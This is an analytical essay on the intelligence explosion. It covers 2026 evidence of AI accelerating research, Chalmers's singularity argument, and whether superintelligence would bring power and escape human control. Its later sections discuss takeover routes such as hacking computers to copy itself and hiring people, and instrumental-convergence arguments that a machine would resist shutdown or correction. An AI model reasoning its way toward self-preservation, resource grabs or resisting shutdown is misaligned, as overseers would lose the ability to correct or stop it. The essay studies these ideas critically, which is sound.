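Anthropic's engineers each merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. This doesn't show that research sped up eightfold, because much of the extra code may be longer than it needs to be, or may do things that people wouldn't previously have bothered with. At OpenAI, the number of experiments per researcher reached a record in August 2026, but the company also had far more computing power than in 2025, so its researchers would probably have run more experiments even without help from AI.

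Companies can also ask their staff how much AI increases their productivity. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey in Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview, the safety report published with the model, in which staff put their productivity gain at roughly fourfold. Cunningham and colleagues think this is very likely an overestimate. METR surveyed technical workers more widely and got estimates between 1.4 and 2 times. People are not very good at this kind of estimate, because they have to imagine how long a task would have taken without AI. In a 2025 experiment by METR researchers, AI tools made experienced software developers less productive.

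METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, which relied partly on a staff survey. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because the sample was small, the answer options were coarse, the questions were poorly framed, and Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR also said that Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility that research could accelerate substantially before AI automated all of it. This omission is important because a company that watches only for full automation could miss a large speed-up that people and machines achieved together.

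A better approach is to measure progress itself and then work out how much of it is due to AI. In its system card for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, Anthropic reported finding no sustained doubling of progress due to AI. This result is also self-reported, though it is less flattering to the company's technology than most of the others.

An outside evaluation may point to faster progress. Between August and October 2026, METR examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. The website Globaia summarizes the result as about twice the pace of progress and links this to well-specified tasks. This need not contradict the system card, because the pace may have doubled only on such tasks, or too recently to count as sustained. A laboratory's progress can also speed up because it buys more chips or hires more people.

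The same difficulty affects any chart of rising test scores. The best-known summary is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from dozens of benchmarks into one score. Epoch AI finds that the highest score has risen by a steady 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, while models without reasoning training have gained 6 points a year. Progress therefore sped up when a new training method arrived, but it has not sped up further since.

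Some people saw Mythos Preview as a break from that line. According to hugobowne's notes in *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, Anthropic saw an upward bend in its own version of the index and credited it to human research. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd thought an upward curve in benchmark results would be the clearest sign of an acceleration. He concluded that AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not by enough to speed up progress greatly.

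Ramez Naam examined the laboratories' charts in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (September 2026) and was more sceptical. He read OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. That is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's statement that its agents' success rates were generally rising, but they could both be true if they refer to different tasks. Either way, the published charts show a much larger change in how researchers work than in how fast the models improve.

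### Whether the speed-up feeds on itself

AI could double the speed of research, which could then level off. An intelligence explosion requires the faster research to produce AI that speeds up research again, and by enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of the problems. Cunningham and colleagues tried to estimate whether this is happening.

They ask about a "self-sustaining acceleration", in which AI progress keeps getting faster even if the number of human researchers and the computing power for training stay the same. They reserve the term "intelligence explosion" for capabilities becoming infinite in a finite time. They are therefore testing for something weaker, which is closer to what Good and Chalmers had in mind.

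In their model, better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI finds better algorithms. The strength of this loop is the product of three numbers, and progress accelerates by itself if the product is greater than 1:

- *The return to research* is how much algorithms improve for a given increase in research effort. This is the ratio r from the research-growth model. The paper sets it at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both been tripling every year.
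- *The response of capability to algorithms* is about 6.5. In practice this means that a doubling of algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points to a model's ECI score.
- *The response of research effort to capability* is how much more research gets done when the models are one ECI point better. Cunningham and colleagues found almost no direct evidence for this number, so they worked out how large it would have to be.

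With the other two at 1 and 6.5, the missing number must be more than 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each additional ECI point would have to raise research productivity by about 15%. At that rate, doubling the efficiency of the algorithms adds 4.5 points, those points roughly double the research effort, and the extra effort is just enough to keep the percentage growth from falling. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would reach the threshold if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 made its research 15% more productive.

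Cunningham and colleagues then roughly estimated the real figure by comparing Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 with its first coding agent, to Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. They assumed that AI gave engineers no clear benefit at the start of that period and the fourfold benefit from the staff survey at the end. A fourfold gain over 16 points compounds at about 9% per point. For the average to be 15%, researchers would have had to become roughly ten times as productive over the same 16 points.

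The paper concludes that the loop is not yet strong enough to sustain itself, although it seems to be getting stronger. This conclusion is safer than it looks, because the fourfold figure is probably too high and describes how much faster people do their own tasks. Research also depends on experiments and computing power, which AI does not multiply.

But an average over 16 points can hide a recent change. If the whole fourfold gain had come from the last eight points, each would have added 19%, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues accept that the response is probably rising, since the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

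The return to research is uncertain too. The tripling of algorithmic efficiency comes from a 2024 estimate that covers only the first stage of training. Another estimate the paper lists, for the whole process, is a tenfold improvement each year. If that is right and research effort still triples, the return is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to between 7% and 8% per point, which would put the 9% estimate above it. A twofold gain in productivity, the top of METR's survey range, is a little over 4% per point and would still be below the threshold.

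Research effort may also be growing faster, which would count toward the opposite answer. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If effort is rising much faster than threefold a year but algorithms are not improving that fast, each unit of effort is achieving less. On these numbers, "not yet" is the more likely answer, but choosing different published estimates can reverse it.

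### Spurts that stop

Even if the product rises above 1, it may not stay there. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of an AI that speeds up only one part of model training. If two necessary processes each use half the computation, and AI nearly eliminates the computation needed for one, training becomes about twice as efficient and then stops improving until somebody makes progress on the other. Some parts also have little room for improvement. If the code that runs on the chips uses half of their capacity, the best possible code can only double the speed. Progress would accelerate for a while and then slow down, which Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt.

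Such spurts are most likely where a computer can check the answer with little computation, as in programming, mathematics and making a model run faster. Cunningham and colleagues therefore distinguish narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad ones, which matter to the rest of the economy. AI might become extraordinarily good at improving its own scores on such tasks while improving at everything else no faster than before. They think narrow acceleration is more likely than broad acceleration in the near term, though a narrow system might discover a way of learning that is useful everywhere.

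Better algorithms might also help only on larger machines. An appendix illustrates this with an extreme case, in which capability equals computing power multiplied by the lower of computing power and algorithmic efficiency. If computing power is fixed at 100, raising efficiency from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000, but raising it from 100 to a million adds nothing. There is evidence that algorithmic progress has been faster for large models than for small ones. To the extent that it has, many automated researchers sharing a fixed stock of chips would face a milder version of the same limit.

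The supply of chips can also grow, however. Better models bring in more revenue and investment, which pay for more computing power and data, which produce better models. Cunningham and colleagues include this economic loop in a fuller version of the model, where its strength adds to that of the research loop. The total could therefore exceed 1 even while the research loop alone is below 1. Their 15% threshold covers only the research loop. They leave out the economic loop mainly to keep the calculation simple, and because they expect large economic effects to take longer.

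Another model from the same month, in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), focuses more on delay. An improvement has to go through a whole development process before it increases research ability, and some of the potential gain may be lost on the way. If the delays are long, the effects of even a strong feedback loop would appear slowly. A year of steady progress is therefore better evidence that no fast explosion is under way than that the loop is weak.

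### What people expect, and what would show it

In September 2026 Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki, Anthropic's Jack Clark and others published a paper on a possible intelligence explosion. Their concern is compatible with Cunningham and colleagues' result, which covers the period since February 2025 and does not rule out self-sustaining acceleration soon.

In May 2026 Clark gave a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 there would be an AI system able to build its own successor without human help. Even such a system might not lead to an intelligence explosion, because the gains could shrink over later generations, as McDermott suggested.

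METR asked about acceleration more directly in a pilot survey published in August 2025. It asked experts and superforecasters (people with a strong record of predicting events) how likely it was that growth in "effective compute" would become three times as fast by 2029. Effective compute is computing power adjusted for better algorithms. The median answer was 20% among experts and 8% among superforecasters. Both groups answered before most of the changes at Anthropic and OpenAI described above, and they might well give higher numbers now. The question also covers acceleration from any cause, including a surge in spending on chips, and a single threefold speed-up could be temporary.

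Even if the published shares of AI work reached 100% at AL4, we could infer little from them about an explosion, because people would still choose and supervise every task. A large share at AL5 would be more significant because the supply of human researchers would no longer limit the pace of research, though the supply of computing power still might.

The ECI trend is more useful. A straight line on this index means that effective compute is growing by about the same percentage each year, so an explosion should make the line curve upward. The recent slope can be explained without an explosion. Training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year, and algorithmic efficiency has grown threefold a year by the 2024 estimate. Together they multiply effective compute by 12 to 15 each year. The index rises 6.5 points for every 2.7-fold increase in effective compute, so this growth should add 16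 to 18 points a year. The actual rise, 14 points a year, is slightly smaller. This check is crude, but it leaves no extra progress for a feedback loop to explain.

If the line did bend upward, the strength of the evidence would depend on the inputs. A steeper rise in a year when laboratories had doubled their spending on chips would be weak evidence. A rise that kept getting steeper while staff and computing power stayed roughly constant would be very strong evidence, and stronger still if it appeared in messy tasks as well as in mathematics and programming. But if agents took over more and more of the research for several years and the line stayed straight, that would suggest that the remaining bottlenecks were offsetting the gains.

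The most direct measure would be how much extra research each ECI point makes possible, which Cunningham and colleagues had to leave unspecified. A laboratory could estimate this by randomly assigning teams a newer or older model and comparing what they achieved. Cunningham and colleagues also want companies to publish how fast their algorithms are improving, how they divide research spending between people and different uses of computing, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. Most of this information exists only inside the companies. Anthropic, which has joined the calls to slow development, plans to bring in evaluators from several outside organizations and give them access to its systems and data comparable to that of its own employees.

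## Whether greater intelligence would bring greater power

If an AI kept getting better at designing AI and at little else, it would matter mostly to AI researchers. Cunningham and colleagues' narrow acceleration would be much like this. People hope for or fear an intelligence explosion because they expect the machines to become equally good at curing diseases, making weapons or getting their own way. Chalmers accepts that an explosion in design ability does not guarantee gains in other abilities, so he adds a premise that those abilities would increase too.

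### Abilities that might rise with design ability

Chalmers gives a version of his argument that does not rely on the concept of intelligence. He uses G for the self-amplifying capacity, such as programming ability, and H for any capacity that people care about. If large enough gains in G always bring gains in H, an explosion in G will also raise H. In Good's paragraph, intelligence is both G and H, so it is easy to miss that the argument needs a premise linking the two.

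Chalmers's exact condition is that G "loosely tracks" H. For any level of H, however high, there must be a level of G above which every system of the relevant kind exceeds that level of H. This is much weaker than the proportionality thesis, because it doesn't specify how much G must rise for each gain in H. In one of his examples, a hundredfold gain in H requires a thousandfold gain in G. If each generation improves G by 10%, that takes 73 generations, instead of the 49 needed if H rose in proportion to G.

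The condition would still hold if each gain in H required a far larger increase in G. Suppose that H rises by one point whenever G rises tenfold, and that people score 100 on G and 2 on H. A machine with a hundred times our H would need a G of 10²⁰⁰, which presumably no physical system will ever reach. H would hardly rise in practice, even though it has no theoretical limit. Other capacities do have a limit. Nobody can get better at predicting fair coin tosses, and some very important skills, such as forecasting the course of a war, may also depend a fair amount on chance.

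Chalmers argues that H could still explode if the link between G and H is weak, as long as G tracks H′, the ability to *build* systems that have H. A brilliant designer might be miserable and still know how to make a happy machine, so happiness could explode among the machines that designers build even if it never rose among the designers. But some designer has to want to build such machines, so the link depends on motives as well as ability. The designer also needs a way to tell whether it has succeeded, which is easy if the machine is meant to play Go and very hard if it is meant to be wise.

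Chalmers's examples of H include doing science, creating weapons, taking over the world, bringing about world peace and being happy. He finds the link with intelligence more plausible for science than for happiness, and expects it to be stronger for calculation than for wisdom. He says little about why, but these capacities depend on very different things. Much of science is modelling, programming and proof, which are close to what an AI designer does, though experiments also take equipment and time. Persuasion, which is not on his list, depends on an audience that may grow wary once it knows it is dealing with a skilled machine.

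Success in war depends on the enemy. If both sides' weapons designers improve at the same rate, neither side gains an advantage, however steeply G rises. Taking over the world is even more clearly relative, since at most one party can do it. Happiness is hardly an ability, and wisdom is partly a matter of choosing what to aim for, at which clever people have no obvious advantage.

People who do well on one kind of mental test usually do well on others. Many psychologists explain this by a general intelligence, *g*, though some critics consider *g* a statistical artefact. Chalmers points out that a correlation among people may not hold among machines. It only has to hold within some type of machine that people can build, however, and he suspects that enough abilities will rise together to make any intelligence explosion interesting. He may well be right, but that depends on how particular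 kinds of machine turn out.

### Doubts about the idea of intelligence

The version with G and H answers critics whose only objection is that intelligence is not a single thing. The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci found that version no better. In a scathing account of Chalmers's New York talk, published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, he complained that Chalmers refused to define AI, AI+ or AI++. Pigliucci wrote that when the audience pressed Chalmers about intelligence, he fell back on an unspecified quantity G, which he tied to unspecified abilities by an unspecified mathematical function.

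This complaint is unfair to the published paper, whatever happened at the talk. In the paper, Chalmers defines all three grades, sorts the possible defeaters into kinds and states exactly what it means for G to track H. But part of the complaint is still right, because a precise definition of a link is not evidence that any two real abilities are linked in that way. Chalmers suggests programming as G and some specific reasoning ability as H, but his only support for the connection is that it is "not unreasonable".

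Chalmers reports a different worry from Daniel Dennett, who thought that any measure of intelligence people devise will be so centred on human beings that it distorts what it is meant to measure. Chalmers answered that such a measure would at least capture something people care about, so explosive growth on it would still be enormously significant. This answer is good if the measure directly counts what people care about, such as diseases cured, but weaker if the measure is a test. A bar exam is a decent guide to whether a person can practise law, because people who can answer the questions usually have many other skills that the exam doesn't test. A machine might have the answers without those skills, so its score could rise sharply while its usefulness to a client barely changed.

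Greenfield and Heylighen thought machines would lack understanding or a body, and the psychiatrist Chris Nunn thought they would lack a culture. Chalmers replied to Nunn that engineers could put an AI among other intelligent systems or simulate a whole cultural environment, though he conceded that this might take more resources than simulating a brain alone.

These objections do little to show that human-level AI is impossible, but they are stronger as doubts about particular choices of H. According to Awret, Greenfield considers consciousness crucial for values, understanding and wisdom. Chalmers defines intelligence by behaviour, which sets consciousness aside but doesn't guarantee that a system that behaves intelligently in other ways will also behave wisely.

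Heylighen's point still gives reason to doubt how quickly greater intelligence would bring greater power. Awret summarizes him as holding that an AI confined to a virtual world would be much less capable, and that nobody can successfully simulate senses that evolution refined over hundreds of millions of years. Even an AI with a robot body and real surroundings would have to wait until harvest to learn how a new crop had done.

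### Uneven results in 2026

By 2026 AI systems had improved at so many things at once that an intelligence explosion confined to a narrow set of abilities looked less likely than it might have in 2010. Persuasion is a striking example because it seems so remote from programming. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (2026), Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI systems were more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money.

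This does not show that persuasiveness increases with design ability. Language models may have become persuasive because they are trained on an enormous amount of human conversation and argument, rather than because of their skill at programming. If so, further gains in programming might make them little more persuasive.

The evidence from laboratory science is less clear. In September 2026, Reuters reported that Anthropic credited its model, Claude, with a part in discovering an enzyme system (*Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system*). A group in Copenhagen says it had already studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude, according to *The New York Times* (*Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*). If the group is right, Claude was drawing on years of human work. It may still have contributed something valuable,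 but the case is poor evidence that skill with text and code enables an AI to make discoveries about the physical world unaided.

Claude's abilities are uneven even within AI research, where its judgment about goals lags behind its skill at running experiments. Of the abilities Anthropic reports on, that judgment is probably the closest to wisdom.

None of these results measures power. Winning an election or talking an army into a coup differs from winning a donation from a stranger because rivals argue back and the audience has its own interests and allies. The AI systems in the persuasion study also did not own the money they raised and could not have spent it.

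### From ability to position

In 2015 Dennett mocked the singularity as an urban legend, describing it as the moment when AI "surpasses its creators in intelligence and takes over the world". People who take the idea seriously also tend to combine these two events.

One way to link intelligence and power is by definition. In a conversation that Edge published in 2019, Chalmers offered a working definition of intelligence as the ability to fulfil one's goals across a very wide range of goals. Superintelligent machines would then be extremely powerful at achieving their goals "by definition". But a machine that designed brilliant successors and could not get its way would not be superintelligent in this sense. Defenders of the amplification premise would therefore have to show that each generation becomes more *effective*, and evidence about design ability alone would not be enough. Effectiveness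 also depends on things outside the machine, just as a general can achieve far more in command of an army than in prison, though he is equally intelligent in both places.

Thorstad asks why greater intelligence should bring vast power. Human experience offers little support for this idea. Presidents and generals are rarely the most intelligent people in their countries, and the physicists who designed the first atomic bombs did not decide where to drop them.

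A defender can reply that the differences among people are tiny, and that we should compare species instead. Humans dominate chimpanzees because of their brains, despite having weaker muscles. This is a much better comparison for machines as far above us as we are above a mouse. But humans achieved their dominance with language, tools and knowledge built up by very many people over many generations, and a single clever human without any of these would not dominate much. According to Awret, the economist Robin Hanson makes a related point against Chalmers, that we should track the abilities of whole societies rather than those of individual systems. The machine would then have to outdo a civilization, which is much harder than outdoing its cleverest member.

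Bostrom's *Superintelligence* lists six "superpowers" that a machine might use to gain power: improving its own intelligence, strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technological research and economic productivity. The first is close to Chalmers's G, and a machine that had it might use it to acquire the other five. A machine that was good at hacking could take over computers and run more copies of itself, and one that was good at business could earn money and pay people to act for it. A machine could therefore plausibly start with only an internet connection. But each step also requires an opportunity, such as a badly defended computer or an employer who doesn't ask who is doing the work, and defenders with good AI of their own might remove many of these opportunities.

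Bostrom calls the end of this process a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead in technology and other resources large enough for its holder to dominate the world completely. Whether a project gains such a lead depends on how far behind its rivals are. Bostrom thought that the gap between the leader and the nearest follower in a technological race is usually between a few months and a few years. So if the rise to superintelligence takes days or weeks, the leader will probably finish before anyone else starts, but if it takes decades, several projects will probably go through it at the same time.

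A three-month lead that hardly matters today could matter enormously during an intelligence explosion. In a simple example from Chan and colleagues, software efficiency doubles every 4.5 months. If a rival follows the same path three months behind, the leader's software is about 1.6 times as efficient as the rival's. If progress then becomes ten times faster and the rival is still three months behind, the leader's software is about a hundred times as efficient.

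Even a hundredfold lead in software might not be decisive against a country with submarines full of nuclear missiles. And a party with a decisive advantage may not use it. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949, and Bostrom thinks it may have had a decisive strategic advantage or been in a position to get one, but it did not take over the world. Whether a machine would show similar restraint depends on its aims.

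### Whether one system could pull ahead

In *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, a collection based on blog posts from 2008, Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013) argued over whether a single project could get far ahead of the others. Yudkowsky thought one could. In a passage quoted in *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, he predicts "a fast, local increase in capability", over weeks or hours, that would leave one system far smarter than anything else and able to quickly produce technology that would take people decades. Hanson expected a gradual change spread across the economy. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* compares this to the Industrial Revolution, in which different people improved different machines over decades and each new machine gave others something to build on.

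Hanson opened the debate with an imaginary company called UberTool, which owns a set of tools that are useful for improving one another. It keeps the improvements to itself until its costs are low enough for it to enter and dominate most industries. He asked what would convince an investor that the company had even a tiny chance of succeeding. He wrote that bursts of mutual improvement do happen but usually run out quickly, and that no more than three in all of history have substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

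Hanson's real-life example was Douglas Engelbart, who in 1962 proposed using computers to build better tools for people who build computer tools. In 1968 Engelbart's team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing to a thousand professionals. He had understood how powerful computers could be before almost anyone else, and his team was using its own tools to improve them. But by the early 1970s he had lost most of his funding, and the team broke up. Hanson concluded that a few key insights are not enough, because good tools also need thousands of small ones, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

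Yudkowsky thought that Engelbart's loop had been too weak. He put most weight on how quickly a competitor's output feeds into its further improvement, which he called recursivity, and on how steeply the gains from self-improvement build up. He thought these explained why human brains took over and Engelbart did not. The distinction seems sound, since a better computer mouse does not make its user cleverer, whereas a better AI is itself the designer of the next one. Hanson was unsure that he understood "recursivity", and he did not see why an AI would gain more from its early successes than a team of people with good tools.

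Hanson and Yudkowsky agreed on much of the rest. Yudkowsky accepted all the conditions Hanson had listed as affecting how far the best competitor outruns the others. The winner gets further ahead if quality depends on a few crucial choices or if the first to arrive can easily seize something valuable, but stays closer to the others if information leaks or if firms need one another's products. Yudkowsky added that an AI might take over poorly defended computing power on the internet and then defend it against other AIs.

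Hanson used these conditions to explain past transitions. Our form of life seems to have wiped out every other form on Earth, but farming and industry spread much more evenly, which he attributed mainly to information leaking more easily. If he is right, much of the dispute is about whether AI will eliminate its rivals, as early life seems to have done, or spread more evenly, as industry did.

He also told Chalmers that the singularity argument's conclusion was too weak to be significant, because rising IQ scores and culture would eventually make human societies superintelligent anyway. Chalmers replied that scores rise by about three points a decade, or only 90 points in 300 years. Chalmers thought cultural and economic growth might do more, but saw little reason to expect it to produce a gap as large as the one between mice and people within centuries. That seems right about societies without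 advanced AI. If AI spreads widely, though, any single system would have to advance faster than a world that was also using AI.

The evidence up to late 2026 looks more like Hanson's picture. Anthropic and OpenAI announced within weeks of each other that AI was doing a large part of their research, and neither had a large lead. Laboratories hire one another's staff and buy chips from outside suppliers, so information leaks and firms depend on each other, as his list requires. But Yudkowsky's prediction is about what happens once the loop is strong. Cunningham and colleagues estimated that it was not yet strong enough to sustain itself, so the close race so far is weak evidence about what would happen later.

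Governments could also influence how far any one party gets ahead. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends spreading data centres and essential parts of the chip supply chain across democratic countries, to prevent an extreme concentration of power that would be hard to reverse. Such a concentration could occur without any machine escaping control, because a company or government with an obedient superintelligence might gain a decisive strategic advantage over everyone else.

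Machines might also gain power because people hand it to them. A mediocre program that runs a country's electricity grid has more power than a brilliant one that isn't connected to anything. In the discussion that Edge published, Dennett worried that long before superintelligence, people would turn major decisions over to tools that are merely very good at recognizing patterns, and would lose their own skills, just as drivers with GPS have lost the ability to read maps. Chalmers thought that competition would also lead people to hand over decisions. Navigation software used to only show drivers the route, and then Tesla added a button that lets the car follow it. On the stock market or in a war, a side that waits for a person's approval may lose to one that doesn't.

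## Whether superintelligent machines would stay under human control

Human control over AI means that people can decide what AI systems do, and can correct or stop them. A government that hands its electricity grid to a program still has control if engineers can overrule the program or switch it off. Writers often treat the loss of control as part of what superintelligence means. Müller and Cannon (2021) reconstruct the usual argument for catastrophe in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*. The argument's first premise is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. The only support they report for the claim about control is that it is hard to control something more intelligent than oneself. That may be true, but a great deal more has to happen before people are unable to stop an intelligent machine.

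### The premises the argument adds

Written out in full, the argument goes like this:

1. Superintelligent machines will exist.
2. They will have great power, or be able to get it.
3. They will act on aims of their own.
4. Those aims will differ from ours in ways that matter.
5. People will not be able to correct or stop them in time.
6. So people will lose control of them.

The singularity argument supports only the first premise. Power depends on opportunities and rivals as well as ability. Chalmers's induction does not require a machine to want anything, and it works equally well whether machines share all our aims or none of them. In discussing control, Chalmers assumes that AI systems will have goals and preferences, but he calls this a working assumption and admits that it may be a sort of anthropomorphism.

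The speed of an intelligence explosion does make the fifth premise more plausible. Suppose a team needs three months to test a new system properly. If each generation takes a year to design the next, the team finishes with nine months to spare, but if each takes a week, thirteen more generations will have appeared by then. Machines that waited for permission before building their successors would not outrun testing in this way, so speed alone does not establish the premise either.

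The fourth premise is not strictly necessary for the conclusion. If people cannot correct or stop a machine, they have lost control of it even if its aims are excellent. A difference in aims explains why a machine would resist correction and why people should mind losing control. A person who expects superintelligent machines to be kind could accept that we will lose control of them and welcome it.

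The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has a version of the argument that does not mention an intelligence explosion. According to Thorstad's *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), Carlsmith holds that by 2070 people will be able to build powerful AI systems that pursue goals, and will have strong incentives to do so. He argues that systems with the right goals will be much harder to build than systems with the wrong goals that still look attractive to use. Some systems with the wrong goals will seek power over people, and the problem will grow until humanity as a whole has lost its power, which would be an existential catastrophe. Human engineers could build all of these systems themselves, so refuting the singularity argument would not refute Carlsmith's.

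### Limits and values built into the machine

Chalmers calls a safeguard an internal constraint if it concerns what the machine is like inside. One option is to build a machine with no goals of its own, which only answers questions or carries out tasks people specify. This would make the third premise false. Chalmers thinks such a machine would be safer, at least if responsible people control it, and might be a useful first step. But he doubts this would last, because sooner or later somebody will build an AI with a mind more like ours, if only by emulating a brain.

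In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow asks why a machine could not play chess, manage money and direct air traffic without wanting anything, like most technology. The question is reasonable, though he sets it aside for the sake of argument. But people also want machines to do long jobs without supervision. A system that works on a research problem for hours has to choose many steps that nobody specified, so it may behave as if it had aims, whether or not it has any in a deeper sense.

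If machines are going to have aims, people can try to give them good ones. Chalmers sees an advantage here in emulated or enhanced human brains, because they would start with human values, which are imperfect in ways we understand. An emulation's values might still change with its circumstances. For instance, a wish for self-preservation might lead it to care more about other emulations than about biological people. Even flaws we understand could be serious in a being far more powerful than any person.

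With other kinds of AI, designers have to decide what the machine should value. They could tell it to fulfil human values, whatever those are, but it might do this by changing our values to ones that are easier to fulfil. They could make it value science, peace and justice directly, but then it might compete with us for the things we both value. Designers also need a way to give the machine those values. In some systems they could write a utility function, a formula that scores outcomes by how desirable they are. If a machine learns or evolves, they have only indirect influence, through its starting state, the learning method and the behaviour they reward. The leading systems of 2026 are trained, so their makers mostly have this weaker kind of influence.

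A mistake in a machine's values could be disastrous even if the machine were not hostile to anyone. Chalmers thinks we could not expect humans to survive in the long run under a powerful system that values scientific progress but is neutral about human existence. If the system valued all conscious or intelligent life, and humans only as one instance of it, he thinks our chances of survival would be unclear.

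Even if the first machine has values that everyone approves of, its distant successors may not. A machine that values peace has a reason to build successors that value peace too. But in an emergency it might have to create a powerful successor before it could get the values right, and any redesign could have effects that nobody foresaw. Small risks add up over many generations. In the earlier example of steady 10% gains, machines reach a hundred times the human level in the 49th generation. If each step has a 99% chance of preserving the original values, independently of the others, the chance that the values survive all 49 is about 61%.

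This calculation may be too gloomy, since more intelligent designers might also be better at preserving values. In that case, most of the danger would lie in the first few steps. Chalmers's advice fits this view. He would try to make sure that the first generation of AI+ shares our values, then leave those machines to work out how best to pass them on. Yudkowsky instead wanted a proof that a system and everything it builds will always keep certain benign values. Chalmers regards such a proof as an ideal to aim for, but thinks it optimistic to expect one for the first AI+.

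### Hume and Kant

All of this assumes that people can choose a machine's values separately from its intelligence. Chalmers traces the assumption to David Hume, who thought that reason does not determine what to value. On Hume's view, a being could value anything, however intelligent and rational it was. Immanuel Kant thought that some values are more rational than others, and that a fully rational being would be fully moral.

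If Hume is right, no amount of extra intelligence will by itself overturn the values that designers put into a machine. This helps designers who get the values right, but it also means that a machine with terrible values will not correct them just by becoming more intelligent.

If Kant is right, an intelligence explosion might also bring a morality explosion, and the resulting machines would be "supermoral". But people would find it harder to determine the values of later machines, which might reject their predecessors' values as irrational. Kant's view therefore offers some hope of a good outcome but less hope of control. A supermoral machine would presumably refuse an immoral order, and the people who gave it might be unable to tell whether the machine had reasoned better than they had or had gone wrong.

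Chalmers leans toward Hume but is not certain. He also points out that Kant may have meant a special kind of rationality that includes morality and need not increase with intelligence. Thorstad notes in passing, in his paper on the singularity hypothesis, that better moral reasoning would count against the usual worries only if the machines also had suitable moral motivation.

### Müller and Cannon on two kinds of intelligence

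Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, a modern view related to Hume's, is that a being's intelligence places almost no limit, in principle, on what it ultimately wants. Even a superintelligence could have a final goal as strange as counting grains of sand or making as many paperclips as possible. Bostrom thinks that Hume's theory of motivation would support the thesis, but that the thesis does not depend on it.

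*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticizes people for switching between the modest claim that a superintelligence could in principle have hostile goals and a much stronger claim about how likely this is. The argument for loss of control needs some version of the stronger claim. Gallow observes that a machine trained for a particular task seems more likely to want to perform that task than to want any of the countless other things a mind could want.

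Müller and Cannon have a more basic objection, which is that the argument uses "intelligence" in two senses. They accept that superintelligence is possible, but only in the sense of *general* intelligence, which is like ours but greater. This is the sense people have in mind when they predict a superintelligence that nobody can control. Müller and Cannon also accept the orthogonality thesis, that intelligence can go with any goal, but only for *instrumental* intelligence, which is skill at finding means to a given end. If the word changes its meaning between the premises, the conclusion does not follow.

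The objection depends on whether the same kind of intelligence could pose the danger people fear without reflecting on its goals. Müller and Cannon argue that a general intelligence would be able to reflect on its goals. A person brought up to care only about paperclips could come to think this was a silly way to live, and a superintelligence should be able to do at least as well. A purely instrumental intelligence might not reflect on its goals, but they doubt it would be dangerous on the scale people fear. A chess program plays better than any human and threatens nobody, because it deals only with positions on the board.

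The AI researcher Steve Omohundro imagined a chess computer whose goal is to play as well as possible. It works out that more computing power, a secure supply of electricity and its own survival would all help. In the worst case, it concludes that killing everyone is the safest way to achieve its goal. Müller and Cannon reply that a machine that can reason about things outside the game is no longer merely instrumental, so it should also be able to question whether chess is worth it. They imagine a vastly improved Go program that can think "I cannot win at Go if I am turned off" but not "Some things are more important than me winning at Go," and they find this limit arbitrary.

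A line between the two thoughts would be arbitrary, but a defender of the orthogonality thesis does not have to draw one. The Go program could have both thoughts. To conclude that something else is more important than winning, it needs a standard of importance, and if winning is the only thing it ultimately values, nothing else will meet that standard. It might understand that people care about other things without being moved by this, just as a poker player can understand that her opponent wants to win without being moved by it. So the thesis is compatible with reflection and denies only that reflection must lead every intelligent being to decent goals.

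Müller and Cannon anticipate such replies. They say that these replies must assume either that no goal is really better than another, or that a being could see what is right and have no motivation to do it, and that people who warn about AI rarely state or defend these assumptions. It is fair to expect a defense, since philosophers have argued about both assumptions for centuries. Müller and Cannon also say that if no goal is better than any other, extinction is a "risk" only from our point of view. This objection is less serious, because people who would rather not die have a reason to avoid extinction even if it is bad only from their point of view.

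Even if the objection succeeds, it does not show that people would stay in control, because a machine that can revise its goals can also revise the ones we gave it. Müller and Cannon think there are some arguments that human extinction would be ethically the best solution, and that a superintelligent being might accept them, though they do not hold this view themselves. The objection does weaken the picture of a superintelligence that covers the Earth with paperclips without ever questioning that goal. Müller and Cannon still expect that highly capable instrumental AI could do very serious damage if people design or use it badly.

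### Different aims, similar means

Omohundro and Bostrom argued that a machine with odd aims probably would not let people switch it off, because some things are useful for almost any aim. This is the thesis of instrumental convergence. Bostrom lists survival, keeping one's present goals, better thinking, better technology and more resources. The AI researcher Stuart Russell gives the example of a robot that has to fetch coffee. Even if nobody gives it a desire to survive, it has a reason to avoid being switched off, because it couldn't then fetch the coffee. The thesis connects the fourth premise to the fifth, because if it is true, machines with many different aims would have a reason to resist correction.

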